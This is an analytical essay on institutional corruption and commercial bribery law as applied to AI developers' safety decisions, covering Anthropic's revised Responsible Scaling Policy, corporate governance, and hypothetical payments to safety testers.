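David Strauss, a law professor, argued in the 1990s that worries about corruption in campaign finance are largely worries about inequality. If everyone had the same amount to give, a politician who changed position to attract donations would be doing roughly what politicians do to attract votes. Richard Hasen (2012), an election-law scholar, similarly noted that Lessig seemed to be concerned with political inequality while distancing himself from egalitarian arguments. Hasen also warned that courts might strike down reforms aimed at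 anything other than quid pro quo corruption, and the Supreme Court's later campaign-finance decisions have proved him right.

In *Corrupt and Unequal, Both*, Lessig (2015) sums up Hasen's advice as giving up "the pretense of corruption talk" and arguing openly for equality. Lessig responds that the political system is both corrupt and unequal. He thinks improper dependence is a separate wrong because it could exist in a more equal system. If a foreign government paid for every candidate's campaign, no American voter would have more influence than another, but Congress would still depend on the wrong people.

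Some theorists accept that corruption is a kind of inequality. The political theorist Mark Warren starts from the norm that everyone affected by a collective decision should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake, and he calls it corruption when people profess this norm but violate it. Companies don't usually profess it. A shareholder with a tenth of the votes is supposed to have more say than one with a thousandth, and outsiders have no vote. It would therefore be hard to find corruption in a company if corruption were only a kind of inequality.

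Thompson's example of auditors suggests that influence can be improper for reasons that have little to do with wealth. He says an auditing firm shouldn't rely entirely on fees from the company it audits. The firm is supposed to report what it finds, but relying on those fees gives it a strong reason to please the client. A developer's testers can be in the same position.

### Vague procedures and disputed purposes

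Other critics ask who decides which procedures are legitimate. Bo Rothstein and Aiysha Varraich, who study corruption, give the example of a union movement that donates to a party, which then passes laws helping unions to recruit members. The party receives a gain and then provides a service, yet this looks like ordinary politics. Thompson answers that citizens and their representatives have to draw the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence by making rules, rather than discover it. People might agree that officials shouldn't own substantial stock in companies their decisions affect, but someone still has to define "substantial" and "affect". Once there is a legitimate rule, breaking it counts as corruption.

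This is a fair answer for a legislature, whose members eventually face the voters. It works less well for a safety framework, because the executives and directors who feel pressure from investors also write the framework and can change it to avoid breaking it.

Theories that rely on purpose have a similar problem. Lessig accepts whatever purpose an institution has. Miller points out that a university that really had changed its priorities could then put profit ahead of education without becoming corrupt. An AI developer could do the same. Miller avoids this by requiring the purpose to be a genuine human good, but people disagree about what good a developer provides, and some think nobody should be building these models at all. Ceva and Ferretti hold that an institution's members keep interpreting and revising its purpose. That is realistic, but it makes an honest revision harder to tell from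 a betrayal. Thompson relies on procedure partly because an institution needs a sound procedure to settle its purposes.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

The September 2023 first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

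Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels. A report by RAND, a research organisation, described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

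The central argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate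 body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

Critics weren't persuaded. PC Gamer ran a headline saying that Anthropic had ditched its "defining safety promise". Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) noted that the change came as the company secured $30 billion in new funding. The timing is notable, but it isn't evidence that any investor asked for the change. Anthropic did not attribute the change to investors. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

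Thompson's theory would treat the $30 billion as an institutional gain, since an AI developer can't work without capital. But nobody has shown the theory's other elements, that investors had special access to the people rewriting the policy and that fundraising tends to subvert Anthropic's process for changing it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The policy takes one precaution of the kind Thompson favours, which is to bar outside reviewers of the risk reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It sets no such condition for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the company's assessment of the risks is adequate.

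If competition alone explains the change, Lessig's definition doesn't cover it, because the pressure is systemic but not strategic. Rival developers put pressure on Anthropic, but presumably to sell their own models, not to make Anthropic drop a pledge. Thompson also excludes market failures from institutional corruption. A race between developers may be just as dangerous as corruption, but it calls for different remedies, such as regulation that binds all of them.

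The argument from competition is weaker under Miller's theory. He describes firms that pay bribes for government contracts because officials ignore any firm that doesn't. Each firm has a reason to pay but still acts corruptly. Thompson also thinks a practice is worse when it is widespread. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the bribing firms', but a firm that refuses to bribe mainly hurts itself, whereas Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the public less safe. If that forecast is reasonable, Miller would have little reason to call the change corrupt, even if the forecast proves wrong. Critics would therefore do better to challenge the forecast than to complain that Anthropic followed its rivals.

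On Ceva and Ferretti's account, whether the directors acted corruptly depends on the agenda they were actually pursuing. The published argument fits the policy's stated aim of ensuring that the models' benefits exceed their costs. If the directors acted on that argument, they can account for what they did. If they mainly wanted to please investors and used the argument as cover, they acted corruptly even if the argument is sound. Outsiders can't tell from the published documents which agenda the directors had. Ceva and Ferretti accept that detecting corruption usually requires officials to question one another from inside the institution.

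### Telling dependence from competition and from a change of mind

Competitive pressure on a developer is hard to separate from investor pressure because some of it comes through investors. A company that falls behind will find it harder to raise its next funding round, and its directors know this without being told.

Imagining each pressure removed in turn helps to identify the reason for the change. If the reason was competition, Anthropic should be willing to restore its promise if every rival agreed to pause on the same terms. If it refused because a pause would delay the revenue that investors expect, the reason was dependence on investors. The two remaining promises offer a partial test, because a company worried only about its rivals should keep them when the conditions are met. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a clear lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information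 to be sure.

A sincere change of view should hold even if the company had already raised all the money it would ever need. Evidence of sincerity would include internal papers that raised the problem with the biology tests well before the funding talks began, and cases in which the same reasoning led the company to decisions its investors disliked.

Different evidence would point to dependence, such as funding terms that reward early releases, investors having seen drafts of the new policy before the Trust did, or a backer the company couldn't replace. Contracts for staged funding would be an obvious place to look.

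Even good evidence that the directors were sincere would not show what had changed their minds. A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to change his mind. A promise to pause serves the same purpose, because the people who make it expect that breaking it may later seem reasonable. Directors can sincerely come to believe whatever makes the next funding round easier. On Ceva and Ferretti's account, that sincerity would count strongly in the directors' favour. Thompson and Lessig would still want to know what had changed the directors' minds, which is partly an empirical question about how money affects judgement.

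## Where do rules made for public officials fail when applied to companies?

*Official and Commercial Bribery* (Green 2013) describes a study in which Green and Matthew Kugler asked people to compare two bribes. In one, a state legislator accepts $20,000 from the head of a company to vote for an office site next to the company's land. In the other, a board member of a private corporation accepts $20,000 from the same man to vote for a site for the corporation's new building. Although the two cases look nearly identical, Green thinks they should be conceptually separate crimes.

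One reason to treat the board member and the legislator differently is that the corporation could have sold the choice of building site itself, by offering to build next to whichever landowner paid it most. The board member wrongly took a payment for something that belonged to his employer, while the legislator sold something that nobody had a right to sell. An AI developer's decision to release a model belongs to the company in much the same way as the choice of site, except that it can endanger people outside the company.

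### Whom the decision-maker serves

An official works for the public, while a director works for the corporation and its stockholders. Suppose a model is likely to help fraudsters rob pensioners who will never learn that a model was involved. An official who ignored the pensioners would be failing at the job. A director of an ordinary corporation who wants to delay the model's release to protect the pensioners has to explain why the delay is good for the company, which may be hard if nobody will ever trace the fraud to the model.

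A public benefit corporation partly repairs this mismatch, because its directors must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors owe those people no duty. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision about the balance is informed and disinterested, and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Very few releases would fail that test. A company can write a stricter rule into its charter, as OpenAI did when it instructed its directors to leave stockholders' returns out of safety decisions. A stated mission can therefore repair the mismatch if it specifies which takes priority when money and safety conflict.

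### Decisions that are for sale

A planning officer who gives permits to the highest bidder commits a crime, even if the money goes to a friend or a favourite charity. Applied to AI developers, the same ban on making decisions in return for money would prohibit ordinary sales, such as giving the strongest model first to the customers who pay most. Customers also pay developers for features, extra capacity and other early access.

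Because of this mismatch, the simplest version of the exchange test, under which trading a decision for a benefit is corrupt, does not work for companies. A company that never made such trades would have no business, so rewording the test cannot fix the problem.

A company can still refuse to sell particular decisions. A newspaper sells advertising space, but its readers would feel cheated if they learned that a restaurant had paid for a good review, even though the critic holds no public office. An AI developer can likewise tell people that its safety test results aren't for sale, which would make it wrong for anyone to buy a pass.

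### Owners who can give orders

Nobody owns a public office, so although a citizen can write to a regulator, one who could dismiss the regulator at will and told it what to decide would have captured it. A founder with 60% of a company's votes can replace the board, and when he tells the directors he wants a model released by March, he is using a power that came with his shares. A test that condemns an owner's pressure simply because the owner is powerful therefore fails for companies. For a similar reason, private bribery law often excuses a payment to an employee if the employer agreed to it, whereas a superior's agreement would not excuse a bribe to a public official.

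Corporate law does limit what powerful owners may do for themselves. Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors* explains that a stockholder with only a third of the votes can count as controlling if they also have the power to manage the company. When a controlling stockholder makes a deal with the company, a court may examine whether it was entirely fair. The company can avoid that examination if its disinterested directors are told all the material facts and approve the deal in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this rule in early 2026, and Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) advises companies to document who was disinterested and what they knew.

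Suppose the founder wants the March release because he owns a second company that will resell the model. The resale contract would be a deal of this kind, but the choice of release date probably wouldn't be, although it could matter far more to everyone else. A developer could fix this by adopting the same procedure for safety decisions in which an owner has a separate interest. The procedure wouldn't apply to an owner who simply wants the company to make money.

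### Who gets the money

Bribery is usually understood as enriching the person who makes the decision. In the second invented case, the $2 billion instalment goes to the developer, and part of a director's job is to bring money into the company. A benefit to the company is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

Pay in shares complicates this. If the head of testing owned $10 million of the developer's stock and a delay lowered the share price by 5%, they would lose $500,000, the same amount the investor in the first case paid for a pass. Yet nobody would have offered them anything or even had a conversation. Caution can also raise a share price, as it seems to have done when Anthropic postponed its training run, but a tester can't count on that.

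A federal official could not normally work in this position. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) bars officials from taking part, even by giving advice, in a particular matter in which they, their spouse, their minor child or a prospective employer has a financial interest. According to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, officials who own a company's stock must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's finances, even if the share price wouldn't move. Officials can get a waiver if they disclose the interest beforehand and the person responsible for their appointment finds in writing that it is too small to matter.

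Delaware law starts from nearly the opposite position. Owning stock in a public benefit corporation does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing returns against the public benefit. This makes sense for stockholders, since a director who owns shares gains and loses with them, but less sense for outsiders, who bear some of the risk and get none of the gain.

A developer can't copy the federal rule in full, because if everyone with shares had to recuse themselves, there might be nobody left who understood the model. But it could pay in cash, rather than shares, the few people who run and judge the most important tests, and have someone else check their work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that every consequential decision be challenged beforehand by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on its going ahead.

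### Which decisions count

Bribery law uses the *McDonnell* test to distinguish official acts from everything else an official does. An act can be official even if no statute lists it. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2044 Particular Elements* cites a 1914 Supreme Court case for the rule that established practice within a department is enough to make an act official.

Companies have no equivalent category. A product manager who cuts a model's testing from four weeks to two may have made the most dangerous decision in its development, but has formally only changed a schedule.

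This is probably the easiest mismatch to repair, and California has already started. *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which include certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments as part of "the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The developer must then follow the framework, so one that promised four weeks of testing would now break the law by cutting them to two.

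This fix has limits. A developer can rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, the penalty for breaking the promise is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the $2 billion instalment. The law also doesn't restrict who may pressure the people making safety decisions. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published a false result its head of testing had sold might be liable. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company deceived by its own tester could rely on that exemption.

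Outside audits would make quiet changes easier to catch. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois became the first state to require them every year. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

### Who can object

When an official takes a bribe, prosecutors usually bring the case on behalf of the people harmed, and voters can remove the official if the post is elected. People a company puts at risk have no vote, and in Delaware only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

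Two thousand people with $1,000 of shares each could reach that threshold together, and a campaign group might well organise them. They would still have to meet the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf, which generally include having owned the shares when the company made the decision. They would also have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

Injured people can still sue for negligence or a defective product. Before anyone is hurt, the public mostly depends on a government authority to enforce the rules. California and Illinois both leave civil enforcement to the attorney general, who can act roughly as a prosecutor does in a bribery case. The mismatch can therefore be fixed, but only by statute, because a company's mission or public promises don't give outsiders the right to sue.

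### Duties of a role, disclosure and standing aside

Some of the rules for officials don't depend on government. Companies already attach duties to particular roles, require people to disclose their interests, and ask those with a conflict to stand aside. Delaware's procedure for deals with a controlling stockholder relies on all three practices. But it is meant to protect the company and its other stockholders, so the people who hear the disclosure are responsible for the stockholders' interests. For a safety decision, at least one person who hears the disclosure would need to be responsible for the risk to outsiders.

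Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, before acting, a company should record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that names the person who made the decision but not the people who objected, so that junior staff can object safely. They warn that naming the decision-maker becomes "decoration" if the record can't change anything.

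The duties attached to a role can also extend to people outside the company. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can owe fiduciary duties to the people who use their AI assistants. A trustee has such duties because of their position, but they can also arise when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Lange thinks a developer makes this kind of undertaking when it designs an assistant to seem attentive to and concerned for its user. On this view, the developer then owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach those duties even if the user isn't harmed.

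### The case for treating developers as ordinary firms

When Anderson Cooper of CBS remarked that nobody had voted on AI, Dario Amodei agreed and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei replied, "No one, no one, honestly no one." Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) defends the arrangement, arguing that customers tell entrepreneurs what they want, that competition keeps any one company from becoming a tyrant, and that a society that voted on every invention would probably stop inventing things.

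That is a reasonable account of how companies choose features. It works much less well for safety decisions, which matter because they endanger people who never bought the product. A customer who is happy with a model has no reason to stop paying for it even if it also helps someone attack a hospital.

Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wants far more government intervention than Townhall does, but she too would start with ordinary business law. In *Slippery slop*, she complains that AI executives talk as if no laws applied to them. Product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already do, and courts can hold individual executives liable. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She is scornful of self-regulation and cites Meta, whose self-governance efforts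 from about 2018 seemed to her intended to keep the government away. Juries later heard that Meta had been concealing evidence of serious harm to children.

This position supports a good case against talking about corruption at all. Laws about harm apply equally to greedy and high-minded companies, so a court doesn't need to find out whether an investor, a rival or impatience caused a dangerous release. And if people condemn only the developers that break ambitious promises, other developers will learn not to make any.

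The last point is the hardest to answer, but liability has its own problems. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a company that can't pay for a disaster of that size would lose little more from one ten times worse. Mandatory testing would help because it comes before the harm. But it depends on testers reporting what they find, so a legislature that required it would soon need rules about who may pay or pressure the testers.

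### The case for something like a public office

The opposing view starts from the kind of decisions developers make. After Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system, it decided by itself that the model was too dangerous to release and chose the companies that would help fix the flaws. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren't Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) objects that no regulator had been notified and no independent body had evaluated the model. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, similarly argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

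Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls this kind of power "de facto public authority". His main example at Anthropic is the 79-page "constitution" that sets out how Claude should think and behave. In 2023 the company helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for such a document, and the result overlapped with Anthropic's own version by only about half. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) criticizes the new constitution for not mentioning the experiment. Abiri accepts that Anthropic took the work seriously and was open about it, but he doesn't think publishing a document makes its authors accountable to the people it affects.

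Making decisions that affect the public isn't enough to make someone a public official. People who run chemical plants and airlines make decisions that could kill strangers, and nobody treats them as officials. But a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable at a chemical plant, whereas an AI developer still largely decides this for itself. A company that does a regulator's job might reasonably have to accept some of a regulator's duties. If so, those duties should shrink as legislatures take over decisions about acceptable risk.

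A developer's promises provide a firmer basis. When a developer publishes a safety framework, it invites customers, recruits and legislators to rely on that framework, and some legislators may delay writing their own rules. Lange's reasoning about undertakings seems to apply here too, though he limits his argument to users because fiduciary duties are owed to specific people. The public is not a specific person, and its members want different things, including, for some, the model's immediate release. A public promise therefore can't oblige a developer to serve everyone's interests, but it can oblige the developer to keep the promise or change it openly, and not to sell exceptions.

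Abiri would not call even this an office. He points out that social media companies have copied public institutions before, with written rules, appeals and, in Meta's case, a board that works like a court. Such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify the company's power to make them. He wants public institutions to take over that authority. Amodei has moved some way towards this view. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that he told CBS he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratic governments, though it would take years. Obsolete replies that until then public input is little more than market research, because the companies decide whether to use it.

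Khan and Abiri both want legislation. The two views differ most clearly when a company breaks a promise and nobody gets hurt. Suppose a board takes an investor's money to skip a test that it had publicly promised to run, and the model turns out to be harmless. The company got the money and its directors agreed to the deal, so nobody cheated the company, and there are no injured people to compensate. California might fine the developer for breaking its framework, but in a state without such a law, someone who looks only at harm would have no objection. Yet people relied on the test, and the board took money to skip it without telling them. That is a good reason to count the payment as improper, and it doesn't depend on treating directors as public officials.

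## What do bribery and undue influence mean between private parties?

A board that takes an investor's money to skip a promised test has probably not committed commercial bribery in New York. That offence protects employers from people who secretly pay their staff, and here the employer knew about the money and kept it. British law puts more weight on what a reasonable person would expect of someone doing the job. Other rules restrict influence even when no one is paid, including pressure on auditors.

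### Paying someone behind an employer's back

Section 180.00 of New York's Penal Law makes it a crime to give or offer an employee a benefit, without the employer's consent, in order to influence how they handle the employer's affairs (New York State Senate, *Commercial bribing in the second degree*). Making the offer with that intent is a crime even if the employee turns it down. The employee's offence is a little narrower, because they must ask for or take the benefit on an "agreement or understanding" that it will influence them (FindLaw, *Commercial bribe receiving in the second degree*).

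Both offences are misdemeanours punishable by up to 364 days in jail. According to FindLaw's *Commercial bribing in the first degree*, the payer commits a felony if the benefit is worth more than $1,000 and causes the employer more than $250 of economic harm. Harm to anyone else doesn't count towards the $250.

The United States has no general federal ban on commercial bribery, but prosecutors can often use the Travel Act of 1961. The Act sets a prison term of up to five years for using interstate travel or communications to promote certain state crimes, including "bribery". In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered whether "bribery" covered bribes to private employees. Roger Willis analysed seismic data for a Louisiana company that surveyed land and sold the results to oil companies. Duffy LaFont promised him a share of the profits if he stole the data, and Vincent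 Perrin, a consulting geologist, joined the scheme to interpret the data. Willis then reported the scheme to the FBI.

Perrin argued that bribery traditionally meant bribing public officials. The Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that the meaning of bribery had been widening for centuries. The term first covered only judges, then officials generally, and by 1961, 42 states had laws against bribing at least some people in private roles. But the Travel Act relies on the state's definition of the crime, and Louisiana's law, like New York's, applied only if the employer had not consented. If consent makes a payment lawful under state law, federal prosecutors have no state crime on which to base a Travel Act charge.

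Prosecutors can also charge honest-services fraud, which means using the mail or electronic communications in a scheme to deprive someone of another person's honest services. The victim needn't lose money. The Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, gives the example of an employee who buys from a supplier at reasonable prices but takes a kickback. The employer didn't overpay the supplier, but it paid the employee for loyalty it didn't get.

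*Skilling v. United States* (2010) set the limits of honest-services fraud. Prosecutors said that Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, had deprived shareholders of his honest services by overstating the company's financial health while profiting from his pay and shares. The Supreme Court confined the offence to bribes and kickbacks, since a broader reading might have been unconstitutionally vague. Skilling had taken no side payment from a third party, so he had not committed the offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* explains that the bribe or kickback must also violate a fiduciary duty, and that prosecutors can no longer use the offence against self-dealing or conflicts of interest alone.

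A chief executive who hid a bad safety test result to protect the value of their own shares would be in much the same position. They might be guilty of another kind of fraud, but not this one. But a head of testing who hid the same result in return for $500,000 from an investor could face up to 20 years in prison.

Consent used to matter in English criminal law too, though less. A 1906 statute made it a crime to pay an agent "corruptly", and the Court of Appeal interpreted that word in *R v J* (2013), a case about alleged payments to a Commonwealth country's tax officials. The trial judge had ruled that prosecutors must prove the tax authority didn't consent. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that if a commercial employer knows all the facts and agrees to a payment, the payment will usually not be corrupt. But nobody in a British government department, however senior, can agree to a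 bribe for a public official, so Parliament could not have meant secrecy to be part of every offence.

The legal scholar Peter Alldridge would go further. According to a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research, he rejects the idea that bribery is an offence against the relationship between principal and agent. A victim's consent is usually a complete defence to a crime, and he thinks this produces an anomaly in the case of bribery. A head of testing illustrates the anomaly, because the developer employs them but others also rely on what they report.

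### Doing a job improperly

Under the *Bribery Act 2010*, which replaced the 1906 statute, someone performs a role improperly if they fall short of what a reasonable person in the UK would expect of someone doing that type of work. The Act covers public functions, business, employment and work for any organisation, if the person doing the work is expected to act in good faith or impartially, or is in a position of trust because of it. It doesn't mention the employer's consent or use the word "corruptly".

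Under the *Bribery Act 2010*, a payer commits bribery by offering an advantage to bring about or reward improper performance of someone's work, or by offering one when they know or believe that accepting it would itself be improper. The recipient can be guilty in similar ways, in some cases without realising that they acted improperly. The maximum sentence is ten years. According to the Act's official notes, Parliament wanted the law to treat public and private roles equally. The work can take place abroad, and a jury must then ignore local customs unless the country's written law permits or requires them. But British courts can hear the case only if part of the offence took place in the UK or the accused has a close connection with the UK.

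International law still treats private bribery as less serious than bribery of officials. The United Nations (2003) Convention against Corruption obliges countries to criminalise the bribery of their own officials, but under article 21 they need only "consider" doing the same for the private sector. Unlike the public offence, the private one requires that the payer wants the recipient to act "in breach of his or her duties". Under these definitions, someone who pays an official to issue a permit that was due anyway can be guilty, while someone who pays a tester to do an honest test quickly may not be.

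The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/1021* (2026) requires all member states except Denmark to criminalise private bribery, and replaces a weaker framework from 2003. It took effect on May 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Stronger EU-wide rules to fight corruption take effect* (2026), and member states have until June 1, 2028 to put it into national law, as Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) reported. The maximum prison sentence for private bribery must be at least three years, compared with five for bribing an official to breach their duties. For companies, each country can set the maximum fine at 5% of worldwide turnover or at €40 million, or higher. A cloud company with $100 billion in turnover that bribed a tester could therefore face a fine of $5 billion in one country and less than $50 million in another.

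The directive keeps the UN's condition about breach of duty and says that a breach includes, at a minimum, breaking a statutory duty or the professional regulations or instructions that apply within the business. A safety framework could count as such instructions if the company told its staff to follow it. But a company can usually change its own instructions, which is one way the employer's consent could matter again.

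### The $500,000 payment, secret and then approved

An investor who secretly pays a developer's head of testing to pass a model is guilty of commercial bribery in New York, because the head of testing is an employee, the test is part of the developer's affairs, and the developer hasn't agreed to the payment. The head of testing is also guilty, for taking the money on the understanding that the model would pass. The Travel Act would probably apply too if the scheme involved a phone call or an email across state lines.

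Whether the payment is also a felony under New York law depends on how much money the developer lost as a result. Suppose the model sells well and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, but nobody traces the attack to the model. The developer may have lost nothing, so the investor may have committed only a misdemeanour, even though the payment was 500 times the felony threshold. The law measures harm this way because it treats the employer as the victim.

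The payment is also bribery under the British rules, assuming that British courts can hear the case. A reasonable person would expect someone testing whether a model is dangerous to be impartial, and the investor paid the tester not to be. Accepting half a million dollars from someone with a stake in the result is probably improper by itself, even if the model deserved to pass, because nobody expects an impartial tester to do that.

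Now suppose the board approves the payment beforehand. The directors want the model released as much as the investor does, and they record in the minutes that the investor may pay the head of testing $500,000 if the model passes. The public still hears only that the model passed its safety tests.

In New York there is no bribery offence here, because the employer has consented, so the Travel Act charge fails too. Honest-services fraud would also be hard to prove. Proskauer, a law firm, quotes *Skilling*'s description of a typical case, where the victim was deceived and the bribe came from a third party "who had not been deceived". Here the developer, which would have to be the victim, hasn't been deceived either. If it told customers or stockholders that its tests were impartial, it might be liable for misleading them, but that would be a separate wrong with its own conditions.

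The directors' approval might still not count as consent. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a civil case about commissions that lenders paid to car dealers, confirms that consent to such a payment requires disclosure of all material facts. New York courts aren't bound by the decision, but it sets a sensible standard. Directors who thought they were approving an ordinary retention bonus haven't agreed to a payment for a pass. Directors who are also taking the investor's money are in no position to consent for the company, and if only the chief executive knew, it would be hard to say that the employer had agreed.

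Under the *Bribery Act*, approval by a fully informed and honest board has a less certain effect. The defence would argue that an employer decides what it wants from its own staff, and that this employer didn't want impartiality. *R v J* gives that argument some support, although it concerned the old statute. The prosecution would reply that the Act refers to what people expect of the type of work, so one board can't lower the standard for safety testing by private agreement. The prosecution seems to have the better argument if the developer publishes its results as the findings of an impartial test. Its argument would be weaker if the test were an internal exercise unknown outside the company.

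Under European law, the outcome would depend on the national legislation and on what the board did. If the board approved the payment and also changed the staff's instructions, the head of testing might not breach any duty by following the new instructions. If a statute required an honest test, the board could not waive that requirement.

The British standard suits safety testing better, because it covers cases where someone other than the employer may be relying on the tester. New York's rule works well when only the employer's interests are at stake. For example, a developer that lets its purchasing manager accept commissions from a furniture supplier may overpay for chairs, but only the developer bears that loss.

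The drawback of the British standard is that a manager might not know which of a developer's bonuses a jury would think improper. It helps to look at what each bonus depends on. A bonus for finishing all the required tests by June might encourage haste, but the head of testing can collect it even after failing the model, whereas a bonus that depends on the model passing rewards only that result.

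### Paying an outside laboratory

A developer might also hire a separate laboratory to test its models, and English civil law offers little help if someone then bribes the laboratory. In *Hopcraft*, three sets of car buyers sued their lenders for bribery over commissions paid to the dealers who had arranged the credit. The buyers had not been fully informed about the commissions. The UK Supreme Court held that a payment is a bribe in civil law only if the recipient owes someone a fiduciary duty. The dealers owed no such duty, because a dealer trying to sell a car has plainly not undertaken to put the buyer's interests first. One buyer did recover his commission, which was 25% of the sum he had borrowed, but under consumer credit law.

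The court added that a contractual duty to give disinterested advice isn't enough by itself. So a laboratory that promised a developer impartial results and secretly took an investor's money would not be liable for this kind of bribery unless it also owed the developer a duty of loyalty. The developer could still sue it for breach of contract. Under the *Bribery Act*, by contrast, an expectation of impartiality is enough for a criminal case.

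The Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has a provision that fits the laboratory better. It would punish people who present themselves to the public as disinterested judges of goods or services and then take a benefit meant to influence their judgement. It has no exception for an employer's consent. New Jersey and other states have adopted versions of it. The provision covers people in the business of appraising things, so it would probably apply to an independent laboratory but not to a developer's own staff, even if the developer described their work to the public in the same terms.

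### Undue influence in private law

In private law, unlike in campaign finance, undue influence means abusing a relationship of trust or dominance to obtain someone's consent. A court can undo the resulting gift or contract. These cases often involve money, which goes from the person under influence to the person exerting it.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the classic English case on undue influence. Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood and took vows of poverty and obedience. Its rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission from the superior, Miss Skinner. Over several years she gave Miss Skinner about £7,000 for the order, then left and later sued for the part that remained. The Court of Appeal presumed undue influence because a sister under those vows could not easily refuse her superior and had no one independent to consult. It did so without finding that Miss Skinner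 had applied any particular pressure or kept the money for herself. Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue.

The House of Lords restated the English rules on undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a group of cases mostly about wives who had mortgaged their homes to support their husbands' businesses. Someone who wants to undo a transaction can either prove actual pressure or show that they trusted the other party with their affairs and that the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. In the second case, the other party then has to show that the person acted freely, often by proving that the person had independent advice. Banks must take precautions whenever the person guaranteeing a debt has a non-commercial relationship with the borrower. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, thought that people in business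 could generally look after themselves.

American law is similar. Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of contract law, defines undue influence as "unfair persuasion". The person persuaded must either be under the persuader's domination or be justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader won't act against their welfare.

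Two companies with their own lawyers rarely have a relationship like that. When an AI developer and an investor negotiate a $2 billion instalment, each expects the other to look after its own interests. The developer may badly need the money, but that doesn't mean it trusts the investor to make its decisions. A threat that leaves a company with no practical alternative comes under a separate doctrine, economic duress.

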